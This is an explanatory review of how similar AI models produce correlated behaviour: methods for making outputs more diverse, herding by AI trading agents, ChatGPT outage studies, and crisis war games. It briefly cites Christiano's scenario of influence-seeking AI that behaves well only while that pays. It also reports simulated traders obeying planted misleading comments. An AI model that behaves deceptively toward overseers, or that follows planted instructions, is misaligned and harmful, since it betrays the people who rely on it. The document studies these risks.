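The paper reports that its method makes answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse (the last column compared with the first), but a plain list already gives about 60% to 90% of that gain. When people rated pairs of jokes for variety on a scale from 1 to 4, the average rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list, and only slightly further, to 3.01, with probabilities added. For stories, the plain list barely changed the average rating (from 2.74 to 2.76), while adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

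According to *Verbalized Sampling*, the request works because the most typical response to it is a set of answers that resembles the spread the model learned in pretraining. The plain list also works, which suggests that much of the gain has a simpler cause: a model writing a list has its earlier answers in context and can avoid repeating them.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) finds no consistent benefit from asking models to include probabilities in their lists. When models listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers with a plain list and 87.2% with probabilities, while a small Llama model covered 92.4% and 93.8%. Lists can also reduce quality. In *Verbalized Sampling*, writing quality fell somewhat with both kinds of list, though less for larger models, and asking for step-by-step reasoning first avoided the loss. *Gacha Decoding*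 (2026) reports that models asked for several stories with probabilities, but given no instruction about length, wrote single sentences instead of full stories.

### From a list to a decision

A list of five options makes decisions more varied only if users choose differently from it or software draws from it at random. A system that always acts on the first item, or on the one it rates highest, may choose the same thing as before, however varied the other four are. In the coordination experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, it was the random draw that reduced agreement between copies of a model.

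*Verbalized Sampling* includes an experiment in which having a model list several possible replies changed how a simulated person behaved. One model played someone raising money for a children's charity, and another played a person who could donate up to $2. At each turn, the second model wrote several possible replies, and software picked one at random. The distribution of donations was closer to that of real participants than when the model wrote a single reply each turn, especially for larger models. With this method, GPT-4.1 matched the real distribution about as well as a small model trained on the human conversations.

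The simulated donors could use any amount of randomness without harm, but a deployed agent that picks at random from a list of options needs a way to exclude the bad ones first. The probabilities a model writes down don't provide this, because they describe how common an answer is rather than how good it is.

### Changing the reward

Developers can also increase variety by adding a bonus to the reward for rarer answers. Two answers end up equally probable when R(y) + β ln π₀(y) is the same for both. In the charity example, with equally good answers, a 60/40 start and β = 0.05, the rarer answer needs a bonus of 0.05 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.02. This raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.6, equal to the other answer's, so the trained model gives each answer half the time.

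GX-Chen and colleagues apply this idea to every answer that is good enough, raising the reward of the rare ones to compensate for their low starting probability. They report that this increased diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. The result supports their account of the cause, because they changed only the reward.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing an answer's reward by its current probability, so that an answer earns less as it becomes more common. The model then learns to give answers in proportion to their original rewards. If the only two answers are "save", which earns 1.0, and "repair", which earns 0.9, the model would say "save" about 53% of the time. Ordinary training, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, would push that share toward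 100%. The paper argues that the usual penalty only resists this pressure, so developers have to tune it carefully, while the new reward removes the pressure. *PRISM* (2026) lists other methods of this kind, including extra rewards for rare outcomes and for replies that differ in meaning.

Of the remedies discussed here, changing the reward affects decisions most directly, because it changes the probabilities behind a single answer and needs no special request or list. It could also reduce agreement between different companies' models. If each model divided its answers evenly among the same four good options, two models would agree only 25% of the time, whatever their base models favored. But the method depends on a reward that correctly identifies which answers are good enough, and existing reward models are least reliable when several replies are about equally good. Running the finished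 model at a very low temperature would also remove much of the variety. With the variety intact, a client who asks the same question twice could get two different recommendations, which many developers would consider a fault.

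## How similar choices add up in financial markets

A market price reflects everyone's combined orders. When one investor buys a share on a whim and another sells one, the orders offset each other and the price hardly moves, but if thousands of investors have the same whim at once, the price moves even though nothing about the company has changed. Similar choices by AI traders and advisers can therefore affect people who use neither, such as savers whose pensions hold the same shares.

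### The variation that never averages out

Suppose N agents each decide how many shares to buy, where a negative number means a sale. Each agent's decision has variance σ² across situations, and any two agents' decisions have correlation ρ. The price responds to the average decision.

The variance of a sum is the sum of the individual variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. There are N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Taking the average divides the sum by N, and so its variance by N²:

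variance of the average = [Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

As more agents join, the first term shrinks toward zero, but the second stays the same because it doesn't contain N. If ρ is 0, individual quirks cancel out in a large crowd, and if ρ is 1, the average of a million agents varies exactly as much as a single agent.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that made trading decisions. It estimated a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of about 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48.

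| Number of agents | Variance of the average | Variance if agents were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

The average order of a thousand agents this correlated has about half the variance of a single agent's order, while the average order of a thousand independent agents would have a thousandth. The standard deviation of the average order is therefore about 22 times as large for the correlated agents as for the independent ones (0.100 compared with 0.0046).

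The average of N agents' choices is as steady as the average of N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent agents' choices. This number is the variance of one agent divided by the variance of the group's average. With Ross and colleagues' values, it cannot exceed 2.1, however many agents there are. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.68.

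The formula assumes that all orders count equally. If agent i accounts for a share wᵢ of the trading, the first term becomes (1 − ρ)σ² × (w₁² + w₂² + …). A few very large traders can keep this term high, but the floor doesn't change. The formula also describes only how decisions vary around their average. Agents that always buy add nothing to the variance, though together they can keep a price too high.

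### How alike models are as traders

Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap between a share's price and its underlying value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. There is good reason to buy a $100 share that is worth $120, so the researchers used a fitted line to predict each model's orders from the gap and subtracted the predictions. They then correlated the remainders across the scenarios for each of the 21 pairs of models.

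Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated. Together, a pair's average score on MMLU-Pro (a test of knowledge and reasoning) and whether both models came from the same company accounted for 58% of the variation in correlation across pairs. The figure was 47.5% with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Coming from the same company made no significant difference in either analysis.

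The 21 pairs are not independent because each model belongs to six of them. One unusual model can therefore affect more than a quarter of the data, and the reported significance levels are too optimistic. Weak models may also correlate poorly with others because their answers are erratic. The weakest model on the researchers' list is a Llama with 3 billion parameters, and averaging five answers would remove only some of its noise. Part of the trend could therefore come from stronger models being more consistent, without any change in what they are inclined to do.

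The finding about companies is even weaker. The researchers' appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them include only three same-company pairs, too few to establish that the company makes no difference. Ross and colleagues nevertheless argue that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of correlated failures. Wenger and Kenett's creativity tests suggest the same, but both studies compared different models from one company, which is a less extreme case than thousands of agents running on a single model.

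What remains after removing the price gap also isn't necessarily a mistake, because, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge, it includes any sensible response to a trend or an analyst's opinion. The experiment had no human participants, so it can't show that the models' floor is higher than people's.

Recommendations on real stocks are even more uniform by one measure. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology, between February and November 2026. When all three models made a call on the same stock, they all recommended buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. The correlation between one model being right and another being right was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.96) = 1.03 independent advisers. Their majority call was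 right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected from a majority of three independent advisers with the same accuracy.

The 0.96 mostly follows from the unanimity, because models that make the same call on the same stock must be right or wrong together. The measure of unanimity excludes every case where a model advised holding, because Zhang does not count "hold" as a call. DeepSeek recommended selling 205 times, in 27.5% of its calls, while Claude did so 20 times, in 1.8%. Gemini made only 685 calls, so all three models made a call on at most 685 occasions, and at most about 30 of those were not unanimous buys. At least 175 of DeepSeek's sell recommendations must therefore have come when at least one of the other models made no call. The models would disagree more often if "hold" counted as an answer.

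These models also kept recommending purchases after prices fell. Investors who followed them would have supported the market instead of joining a rush to sell. That is helpful if the fall was an overreaction but costly if it was justified.

### Good and bad information in simulated markets

Ross and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of trading in one stock to see how correlated decisions affect prices. The stock's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and dropped to 90 after two-thirds. Some traders placed random orders, and the rest were copies of one language model. Each copy received the current and recent prices, its own holdings and an imprecise estimate of the true value. After each round, the price moved in proportion to net purchases per trader. The researchers ran each setting five times and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the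 price and the true value.

With all three models tested, the tracking error fell steadily as language models replaced random traders. When every trader was a language model, the error depended on how strongly the model reacted to a gap between price and value:

| | Shares ordered per $1 of gap | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
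| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three models on both tests, left the largest error because it traded most cautiously. The improvement over random trading is not surprising, since the models received an estimate of the right answer and only had to act on it. Still, it shows that similar decisions can make a market work better, because the price reaches the right level sooner when all traders react correctly to the same good information.

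In a further experiment, with three runs per setting, every trader also read eight comments in each round. In one version, these were ordinary market remarks with no consistent slant, and the models always traded in the right direction. In the other, all eight comments said that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the traders to use a lower figure. When the true value rose to 120, a trader who believed the comments would have estimated it at between 84 and 96, and so would have sold at a price of 100 when buying was the right choice.

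With the misleading comments, only 68% of the Gemini model's orders went in the right direction, along with 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's. Sonnet was therefore wrong more often than a random trader would be. The tracking error now rose as language models replaced random traders. When all the traders were language models, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of only random traders.

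The comments caused much of this result. Any traders who followed eight unanimous instructions would make the same mistakes, however differently they usually thought. To isolate the effect of the models' similarity, the researchers would need to give the same comments to people or to a mixture of models, but each of their markets used only one model.

Ross and colleagues' own theory explains why a mixture might help only so much. They split the variance of the non-corrective part of a decision into a component shared by one family of models, a component shared by everyone because of common circumstances, and a component unique to each agent. If m unrelated families have equal shares of a large market, the floor is

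floor = variance shared by everyone + (variance shared within a family) / m

Suppose each source contributed half of the floor of 0.010. Mixing two families would lower the floor to 0.0075 and mixing four would lower it to 0.00625, but it could not fall below 0.005 however many families were mixed. Misleading comments that reach every trader increase the part that mixing does not reduce.

Other simulations suggest that a disaster can happen even when agents contribute unequally to it. Tang, Mei and colleagues (*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026) studied simulated economies, stock markets and social networks in which language-model agents produced an extreme event, such as a burst of inflation or a crash. They reran the events with some actions replaced by safe ones and calculated how much each original action added to the final risk, averaged over many combinations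 of the other actions.

Agents tended to raise or lower the risk at the same time, but a small group usually accounted for most of it. The stock markets scored lowest on the researchers' measure of synchronization, at 0.25 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for the economies and 0.42 to 0.73 for the social networks. In the stock markets, a few agents with short-term strategies drove the extreme swings.

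### Thousands of copies trading real money

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest live record of similar agents, taken from a cryptocurrency contest. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded their users' own money. All ran on the same Qwen3 model at a temperature of 0.6. About every five minutes, each agent bought, sold or waited in a market of 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies that people buy for their jokes and popularity. Users could write a strategy and set five sliders, including one for risk.

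Within one hour on March 1, 45% of active agents (1,544 of 3,454) bought the same token, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. Over the contest, the researchers counted 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The average overlap between two agents' portfolios, meaning the tokens both held as a share of the tokens either held, rose from 0.304 to 0.473.

The one-hour rush is striking, but the other two figures are weaker evidence of synchronization than they look. The agents made about 300,000 transactions, or roughly eight per token every ten minutes, so ten sales of one token in that time may not be unusual. The contest also regularly eliminated the weakest token, which forced portfolios to overlap more. Two agents that each hold three tokens at random have an average overlap of 0.16 when 12 tokens are available and 0.37 when six are. And 93% of trades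 took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying and others were selling. Barton and colleagues have no comparable figures for human traders in this market, who may also rush into a new token together.

The software around the model can also make agents' choices similar. On a later platform by the same group, agents trading cryptocurrency futures saw a short list that included the three biggest gainers. They picked the third-biggest gainer 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which the list left out, although the two were alike in other respects. Overall, 46.5% of new positions were in listed assets, compared with the 8.9% expected if agents had chosen at random. Running the agents on models from several vendors would probably not remove this similarity, but showing them different lists might.

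The choice of model still affects how alike copies are. Barton and colleagues replayed 280 recorded situations three times each and required a trade every time. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35% of the situations, while two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. A fleet of Fable 5 agents would therefore trade much more uniformly than a fleet of Qwen 3.7 agents. It would not get better results, because none of the three models chose better than chance.

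### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Many private investors ask a chatbot for advice and then place their own orders. When the chatbot goes down, they all lose its advice at once, for reasons that have nothing to do with the stock market. Xiaoxue He (2026), in *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, used 21 full ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023 and 2024 as a natural experiment. The outages lasted between 16 minutes and six and a half hours.

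The study compares each stock during an outage with the same stock at the same times of day on the previous five trading days. For example, an outage on March 20, 2023 began at 12:41 and lasted past the market's close, which gave 40 five-minute intervals. The study compared these with the same 40 intervals on March 13, 14, 16 and 17, leaving out March 15 because ChatGPT also had an outage that day. This method controls for differences between companies and for regular patterns within the trading day. The final sample has about 1.56 million intervals from 2,340 stocks.

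| | Change during outages |
|---|---|
| Private investors' trading volume | −5.6% |
| Effect of a trade on the price | −15% |
| Volatility specific to one company | −12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | −20.6% |
| Volatility shared by the whole market | −27.5% |

Three indirect measures of disagreement among investors, all based on unusual trading volume, rose during the outages. Stocks also moved together less. Within an industry, the strongest common movement accounted for 14.1% of the variation in returns during outages and 20.8% at the comparison times. Xiaoxue He concludes that ChatGPT makes investors' beliefs more alike (a higher ρ in the variance formula), so individual errors that would otherwise offset each other move the whole market.

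The most direct test of this idea did not support it. If ChatGPT led private investors to trade in the same direction, their orders should have been less one-sided during outages, but one-sidedness did not change significantly. The balance between buying and selling fluctuated more during outages, which fits the idea that ChatGPT makes trading steadier and more coordinated, but is less direct evidence for it.

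A 5.6% drop in private investors' trading also seems too small to easily explain the fall in market-wide volatility. At any moment, this volatility is the same for every stock in the sample, so the 1.56 million intervals provide only 21 outages and their comparison days as evidence about it. A few unusually calm afternoons could have influenced the result. The drop in trading itself remained when the author excluded days with major economic announcements, and did not appear when the author treated the day before each outage as the outage.

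The author lists four limitations: the study covers a single service, contains no record of what people asked or what ChatGPT answered, can't link trades to individual accounts, and includes only stocks that private investors trade heavily. If some investors switched to another chatbot during an outage, the true effect would be larger than the measured one. Because the study covers only ChatGPT, it can't show whether investors spread across ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini would have traded more independently. It also can't show how AI agents would behave if they placed the orders themselves.

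### The same calm, explained differently

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao had already studied eight outages between February and August 2023, according to SMU, their university in Singapore. They too found that trading volume, the price impact of trades and volatility fell when ChatGPT was down, but they attribute these declines to a loss of informed trading. Prices move when traders act on news, so they move less when fewer people can analyze it. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT*, volume fell more for companies with fresh news, and AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run.

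Both explanations predict a quieter market during an outage, so later price changes are a better test. If trades reflect real information, the price should stay at its new level, and if they are an overreaction, it should drift back. Xiaoxue He found that, at ordinary times, heavy selling by private investors preceded a further fall in price within minutes and a recovery within three to five days. This pattern weakened during outages, which favors overreaction. However, most of the differences between outages and ordinary times were only marginally significant, and purchases showed no such reversal.

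*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. In its theoretical model, AI use adds information to the market but also makes traders' errors more correlated, so efficiency first rises with adoption and then declines. Its data suggest that prices absorb information more slowly during ChatGPT outages. Stocks that were more exposed to ChatGPT gained more in efficiency after its launch, and the gains peaked about 10.5 months later, which would be in the fall of 2023. All the outages studied by Cheng, Lin and Zhao came before that peak, while Xiaoxue He's sample continues through 2024. The timing is consistent with this explanation, though other things also changed in the market over those two years.

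Better-informed trading can also be limited to a few users. Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report in *Generative AI and Asset Management* that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned abnormal returns 3% to 5% higher per year than those that did not. They used ChatGPT outages to check that AI was responsible. Other investment companies saw no significant gains, so access to the same models evidently didn't lead everyone to the same trades or results.

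Chatbots could help each investor diversify and still cause herding. If a chatbot advised everyone to buy the same ten unrelated stocks, each portfolio would be well diversified and all of them would be identical. Xiaoxue He cites work by Even-Tov and colleagues, who found that Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT made the holdings within investors' portfolios more correlated and their portfolios more volatile. This suggests that ChatGPT had helped individual investors diversify, but it is only weak evidence about whether their portfolios resembled one another.

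Cao, Wang and Yang (2026) use ChatGPT outages to study liquidity in cryptocurrency markets, where it's less clear what an outage interrupts. Wu (2026) points out in *AIDA* that prices and volumes alone can't show whether an outage affects live trading or only the writing of trading software. Public blockchains record both, so Wu could separate them. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of accounts releasing new trading programs on the Ethereum network fell to 67% of its usual level, while programs already in use continued to trade as before, at least in the two main strategies studied. A language model takes seconds to answer, which is too slow for programs that compete within milliseconds.

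If AI makes such traders more alike, it must do so mainly through the code it helps them write. An AI outage can't reveal this effect, because code that is already running stays just as similar when the service goes down.

### When falling prices cause more selling

Correlated trades do more damage if each fall in price leads to another. Suppose an initial fall of 1% causes selling that lowers the price by a further r%, which causes selling that lowers it by another r²%, and so on. The total fall is 1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r) percent, which is 1.18% if r = 0.15 and 1.54% if r = 0.35.

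Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a theory around such a multiplier, with

r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investing institutions that use AI, ρ is how much their AI signals share the same errors, β is how strongly AI predictions feed back into the values they predict, and λ′ is how much orders move the price. This ρ is related to the correlation in the variance formula but isn't identical to it. A spiral requires all three factors in the numerator to be above zero. If β is zero, similar AI signals make prices more volatile but don't set off a spiral. Meng and Chen accept that AI can improve prices when adoption is moderate, the systems differ and the feedback is weak.

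They estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and conclude that AI makes extreme losses 18% to 54% larger. The evidence for these estimates is limited. The data cover the quarterly holdings of 10,957 American investment managers between 2013 and 2024, but ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, so the AI in question is largely older technology. The estimate of AI adoption also relies on how similar the managers' holdings became, although holdings can converge for other reasons. β comes from how long gaps between prices and values last, which doesn't establish that AI predictions cause those gaps.

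One test separates two explanations for why institutions fall together in a crash. If the cause is debt, their returns should spread apart in a crisis, since some have to sell sooner than others. If the cause is that their AI systems make the same errors, the spread should be about the same in calm and crisis. Among the AI users, returns were 1.08 times as spread out in stressed periods as in calm ones, not a significant difference. Among the other institutions, the ratio was 1.41. The result fits shared errors, but with quarterly data and few crises, the test could easily have missed a real change among the AI users.

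### What financial authorities have concluded

Financial authorities have warned about this risk in general terms but have so far found it limited in practice. In April 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of generative and agentic AI did not yet threaten the financial system as a whole. It expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked regulators for further work on AI agents in financial markets. Advisor Perspectives' *I Built an AI Trading Platform in Six Days. That’s Terrifying*, an opinion article from Bloomberg, quotes this assessment and reports warnings from the Financial Stability Board and the Bank for International Settlements that widespread use of the same models could make markets more correlated and amplify stress. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's committee, has warned of a "monoculture" in which firms no longer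 have a financial reason to choose a different model.

A hydrologist with no trading experience built an automated trading platform in six days with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In the article, the hydrologist objects that regulators look for AI in banks and other supervised firms, while thousands of individuals can now build trading agents with no duty to report them. The proposed remedies include registering all autonomous trading systems and pausing trading when too many orders come from agents built on the same model.

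Barton and colleagues' contest shows that such agents exist outside the supervised system and can rush into the same asset within an hour. But trading in the whole contest came to only about $20 million, in tokens with little connection to the rest of the financial system. Researchers still rely mostly on theory and simulation to study whether larger numbers of agents would move a major market. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI trading agents, finds no studies of their combined effect on markets at scale.

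## Whether AI systems would act alike in a situation new to them

Suppose AI agents manage the batteries in a million homes, and the owners have told them only to keep bills low. The agents usually charge the batteries when electricity is cheap. One evening the grid operator sends a notice unlike any before it, warning that tomorrow's prices may be extreme or that the market may not open. Each agent can charge now or wait, and either choice would be reasonable.

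This situation counts as novel here because neither the examples in a model's training nor the user's instructions determine what to do. If an owner had written "always keep the battery full", the event could still be new, but it wouldn't be novel in this sense because the instruction would cover it. Novelty is a matter of degree, and outsiders can rarely verify it because most companies don't publish their training data.

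### Where the worry comes from

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagined a society so dependent on automated systems that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". The failure starts with a local shock, such as a natural disaster, a cyberattack or a conflict between states. A few systems respond badly and make the disturbance larger. This takes more systems further from the conditions they were trained for, and they start to fail too.

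Christiano was mainly concerned with systems that seek influence, which behave well while it benefits them and stop once a breakdown changes their incentives. The cascade doesn't require that motive. Christiano also expected it to include frightened people, who would fail at the same time.

By 2020, people working on AI safety were debating how similar the AI systems in use would be. Training a large model costs far more than running one, so most organizations will probably use copies of an existing model. A competitor who can't afford a failed training run has good reason to imitate a method that already worked. But the same method can produce different behavior when companies tune their systems on different data for different jobs.

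Regulators have raised a nearer-term version of this worry. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could promote herding because many actors get "the same signal from a base model or data aggregator" (quoted by Ballestero and colleagues). Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) extend this beyond finance in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, suggesting that agents could come to make the same choices about when to share personal data, or adopt the same mistaken view of which online posts deserve protection as free speech.

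Reed and colleagues write that correlated behavior by people is always intentional. This seems too strong, because nearly a third of the students in the one-word comparison listed "oak" as their first tree without trying to match anyone. It is more useful to ask whether AI systems would act more alike than the people they replace.

The argument that they would cause trouble by acting alike needs four premises:

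1. In a novel situation, AI systems fall back on their models' default answers.
2. Models from different vendors share those defaults.
3. The event reaches many systems at about the same time.
4. The systems' actions add up instead of canceling out.

If vendors don't share defaults, the argument can still hold for a single vendor with a large share of the market.

### Defaults and instructions

The bargaining and trading experiments suggest that specific instructions can override a model's defaults, while vague ones let the defaults determine much of its behavior. Descriptions of character may change behavior very little. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had three older OpenAI models simulate teams of American officials in a war game about a naval crisis near Taiwan. The models' decisions didn't differ significantly even when the researchers described the players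 as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

A specific instruction can determine an agent's choice even in an event the user didn't anticipate. For example, a battery owner who has mentioned a medical device at home has given the agent a strong reason to charge the battery.

Tools and memory can also give an agent grounds for a choice that the bare model lacks. One agent might look up a weather forecast, while another might remember that its owner complained about last winter's bills. Laboratory studies that send one short prompt to a bare model leave out this context, so they probably overstate how much deployed systems rely on defaults.

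An agent can also pause and ask its user what to do, and people's answers vary more than agents' decisions. But if the notice arrives at 2 a.m. and nobody replies, a million batteries could all end up waiting, which is as synchronized as if they had all charged.

### Value conflicts that split the models

Most of the measured agreement between models is on familiar questions with an obvious typical answer, such as naming a tree. But models can also agree when humans have no typical answer, as their frequent choice of "serendipity" shows.

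The largest body of evidence that AI systems would act differently comes from requests that developers' written rules don't clearly settle. Several companies train their models to follow a specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for gaps in such documents by forcing models to choose between two good values. One request was about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. Some replies put fairness first, and others put the market first.

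The researchers started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models wrote a request for each pair, along with versions in which the user already leaned toward one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 requests, of which the main results cover about 300,000. Five Claude models, five OpenAI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 answered them. Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale of possible replies for each value, from 0 (strongly opposed to it) to 6 (strongly in favor), and an automated process placed every actual reply on the scales. The measure of disagreement was

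disagreement = the larger of the two standard deviations, one for each value's scores

At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests (about 73%), and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000 (about 23%).

The 73% is easy to reach, because twelve models form 66 pairs and a request counts if even one pair disagrees. The stricter measure, which requires a standard deviation of at least 1.5 for a request to count as high in disagreement, also allows a lot of agreement. If eleven models score 6 and one scores 0, the standard deviation is about 1.7, although 55 of the 66 pairs (83%) agree perfectly. Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most frequent outliers, but for synchronization, the behavior of the other eleven models matters more than that of a single outlier.

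The study also had no human participants. It scored only one reply per model, so some of the disagreement may be variation between runs. The requests were meant to be divisive, so the 23% figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

Even so, the study is strong evidence against the idea that all models share one default. Models from the same company often disagreed too. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers still had 9,245 requests on which Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet strongly disagreed, and 21,953 on which OpenAI's o3 and its smaller relative o4-mini did. Much of the difference between the Claude models on biology came from a safety filter that only Opus had. Each company's models also had recognizable leanings, with Claude models more often expressing ethical responsibility, for instance, and OpenAI's more often favoring efficiency.

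The models disagreed most often where the rules seem not to settle what to do. On 9.7% of the requests that divided them most, the judges found that all five OpenAI models had broken the company's own specification or couldn't rule it out, compared with 0.7% of the requests that divided them least. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues argue that unclear or conflicting rules give a model inconsistent signals in training and leave more room for its behavior to differ from that of other models. If they are right, models should act less alike in new situations, at least when the new element is a conflict between values.

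### Crisis games

War games and crisis exercises come closer to a direct test because they present an invented emergency with several defensible responses. Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices of 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with those of three language models. How often GPT-3.5 chose an action did not differ significantly from how often the experts did for 16 of the 21 possible actions, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 was more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, while the other two favored intelligence gathering and cyber operations. All three models came from one company, so the study can't show whether models from different companies share the same defaults.

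*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models from six companies with American MBA students. Groups of students had represented governments or organizations in four exercises, which covered the Middle East, tensions between the US, China and Taiwan, the Arctic, and a wildfire in the US. In each round, each group chose one economic, one security and one political action, each from a list of three to six. The models received the same briefings and lists.

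The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.41 among the six models and 0.39 with the students included as a seventh player. If the overall figure is roughly the average over pairs, the six model-student pairs must average about 0.34, since (15 × 0.41 + 6 × 0.34) / 21 = 0.39. On that estimate, models agreed with each other only slightly more than with the students. But because the study counted the students as one player, it can't show how often two groups of students would have agreed, which we would need to know to judge whether models act more alike than people do.

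The models' choices matched the students' 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second, when the match was about what random choice from three to six options would give. The models also agreed less with each other in the second round. Solopova and colleagues suggest that shared defaults explain the early agreement and that models diverge as a situation develops.

The published prompt requires moves for both rounds at once, so the models had to plan their second moves without learning how the first had turned out, whereas the students had discussed the results. The drop in agreement is therefore better evidence about long plans than about reactions to events.

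In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 turn-based games. They chose from 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which scored 1,000 on an escalation scale. Claude's most escalatory action in a typical game scored about 850. GPT-5.2's scored 175 in games without a deadline and 900 in games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause. Gemini was erratic and was the only model to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately.

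The models differed in how far they escalated, but in about 650 choices, none of them ever picked any of the eight concessions, even when losing. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, in 6.9% of choices. A group of agents can therefore act differently from one another and still all avoid the same options. Payne's study had no human players, who might also have refused to concede in a game they wanted to win.

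Models can also shift their behavior in the same direction but reach different outcomes. Adl and Williams (2026), in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, ran 3,604 games about a crisis over Greenland, with eight models in roles such as the United States, Denmark and Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion, but only three ever reached a peaceful American acquisition of the island, which happened in 1.9% of games. In Solopova and colleagues' exercises, too, all six models chose more severe actions in the second round, though the available options may have encouraged this. People might well react to a threat in the same direction too, and neither study shows whether the models' reactions were more uniform than people's would be.

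These games mostly leave out differences in language, which are another source of variety. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne's games were all in English and asks whether other languages would strengthen a model's restraint. Small changes in wording can also affect responses, as they did in the 11–20 game, so agents may respond differently to the same new event if it is described to them in different words.

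In the evidence so far, models from different vendors often shift their choices in the same direction, or tend to avoid the same options, without making exactly the same choice. Shifting in the same direction may be enough to cause problems in a market or on a power grid.

### One event, many systems

A public notice, a news report or an error in a widely used data feed can reach every agent within seconds. Other events affect only some agents, such as a flood in one region or a change in one bank's terms. Christiano's cascade can start without every agent reacting at once, because each group of agents that reacts creates a new event for the rest.

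Fast reactions can make agents act at the same time even if they are no more alike than people. Suppose 60% of investors decide to sell after some news. If people place their orders evenly over a week of trading, which has 390 five-minute periods, about 0.15% of all investors sell in each period. If agents check the market every five minutes, as those in the cryptocurrency contest did, the whole 60% can sell in one period. The agreement rate is the same in both cases, but the second is far more disruptive. Slowing or staggering the agents' reactions would help without changing the models, since agents that act later can see the effect of earlier orders.

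Reed and colleagues treat dependence on a few cloud and model providers as a separate risk. When a provider fails, all the agents that rely on it stop at the same time, even if they would have made different choices.

### Four vendors and one choice

Market concentration and similarity between vendors both make a population of agents more uniform, and they are easy to confuse. In the home battery example, four vendors might supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the agents. The agents from any one vendor all make the same choice, to charge or to wait.

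If the four vendors' models choose independently between two equally likely options, there are 16 equally likely outcomes. At least 90% of the agents act alike in the two outcomes where all the models agree and the two where only the smallest vendor's models differ, or a quarter of the time. If the vendors share one default, at least 90% of the agents always act alike.

The next table shows how often at least 90% of agents act alike. It adds an intermediate case, in which each vendor's model independently has an 80% chance of making the more typical choice.

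| | Independent, 50% each | Independent, 80% typical | One shared default |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vendor | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four vendors (40/30/20/10) | 25% | 52% | 100% |
| Ten equal vendors | 2% | 38% | 100% |

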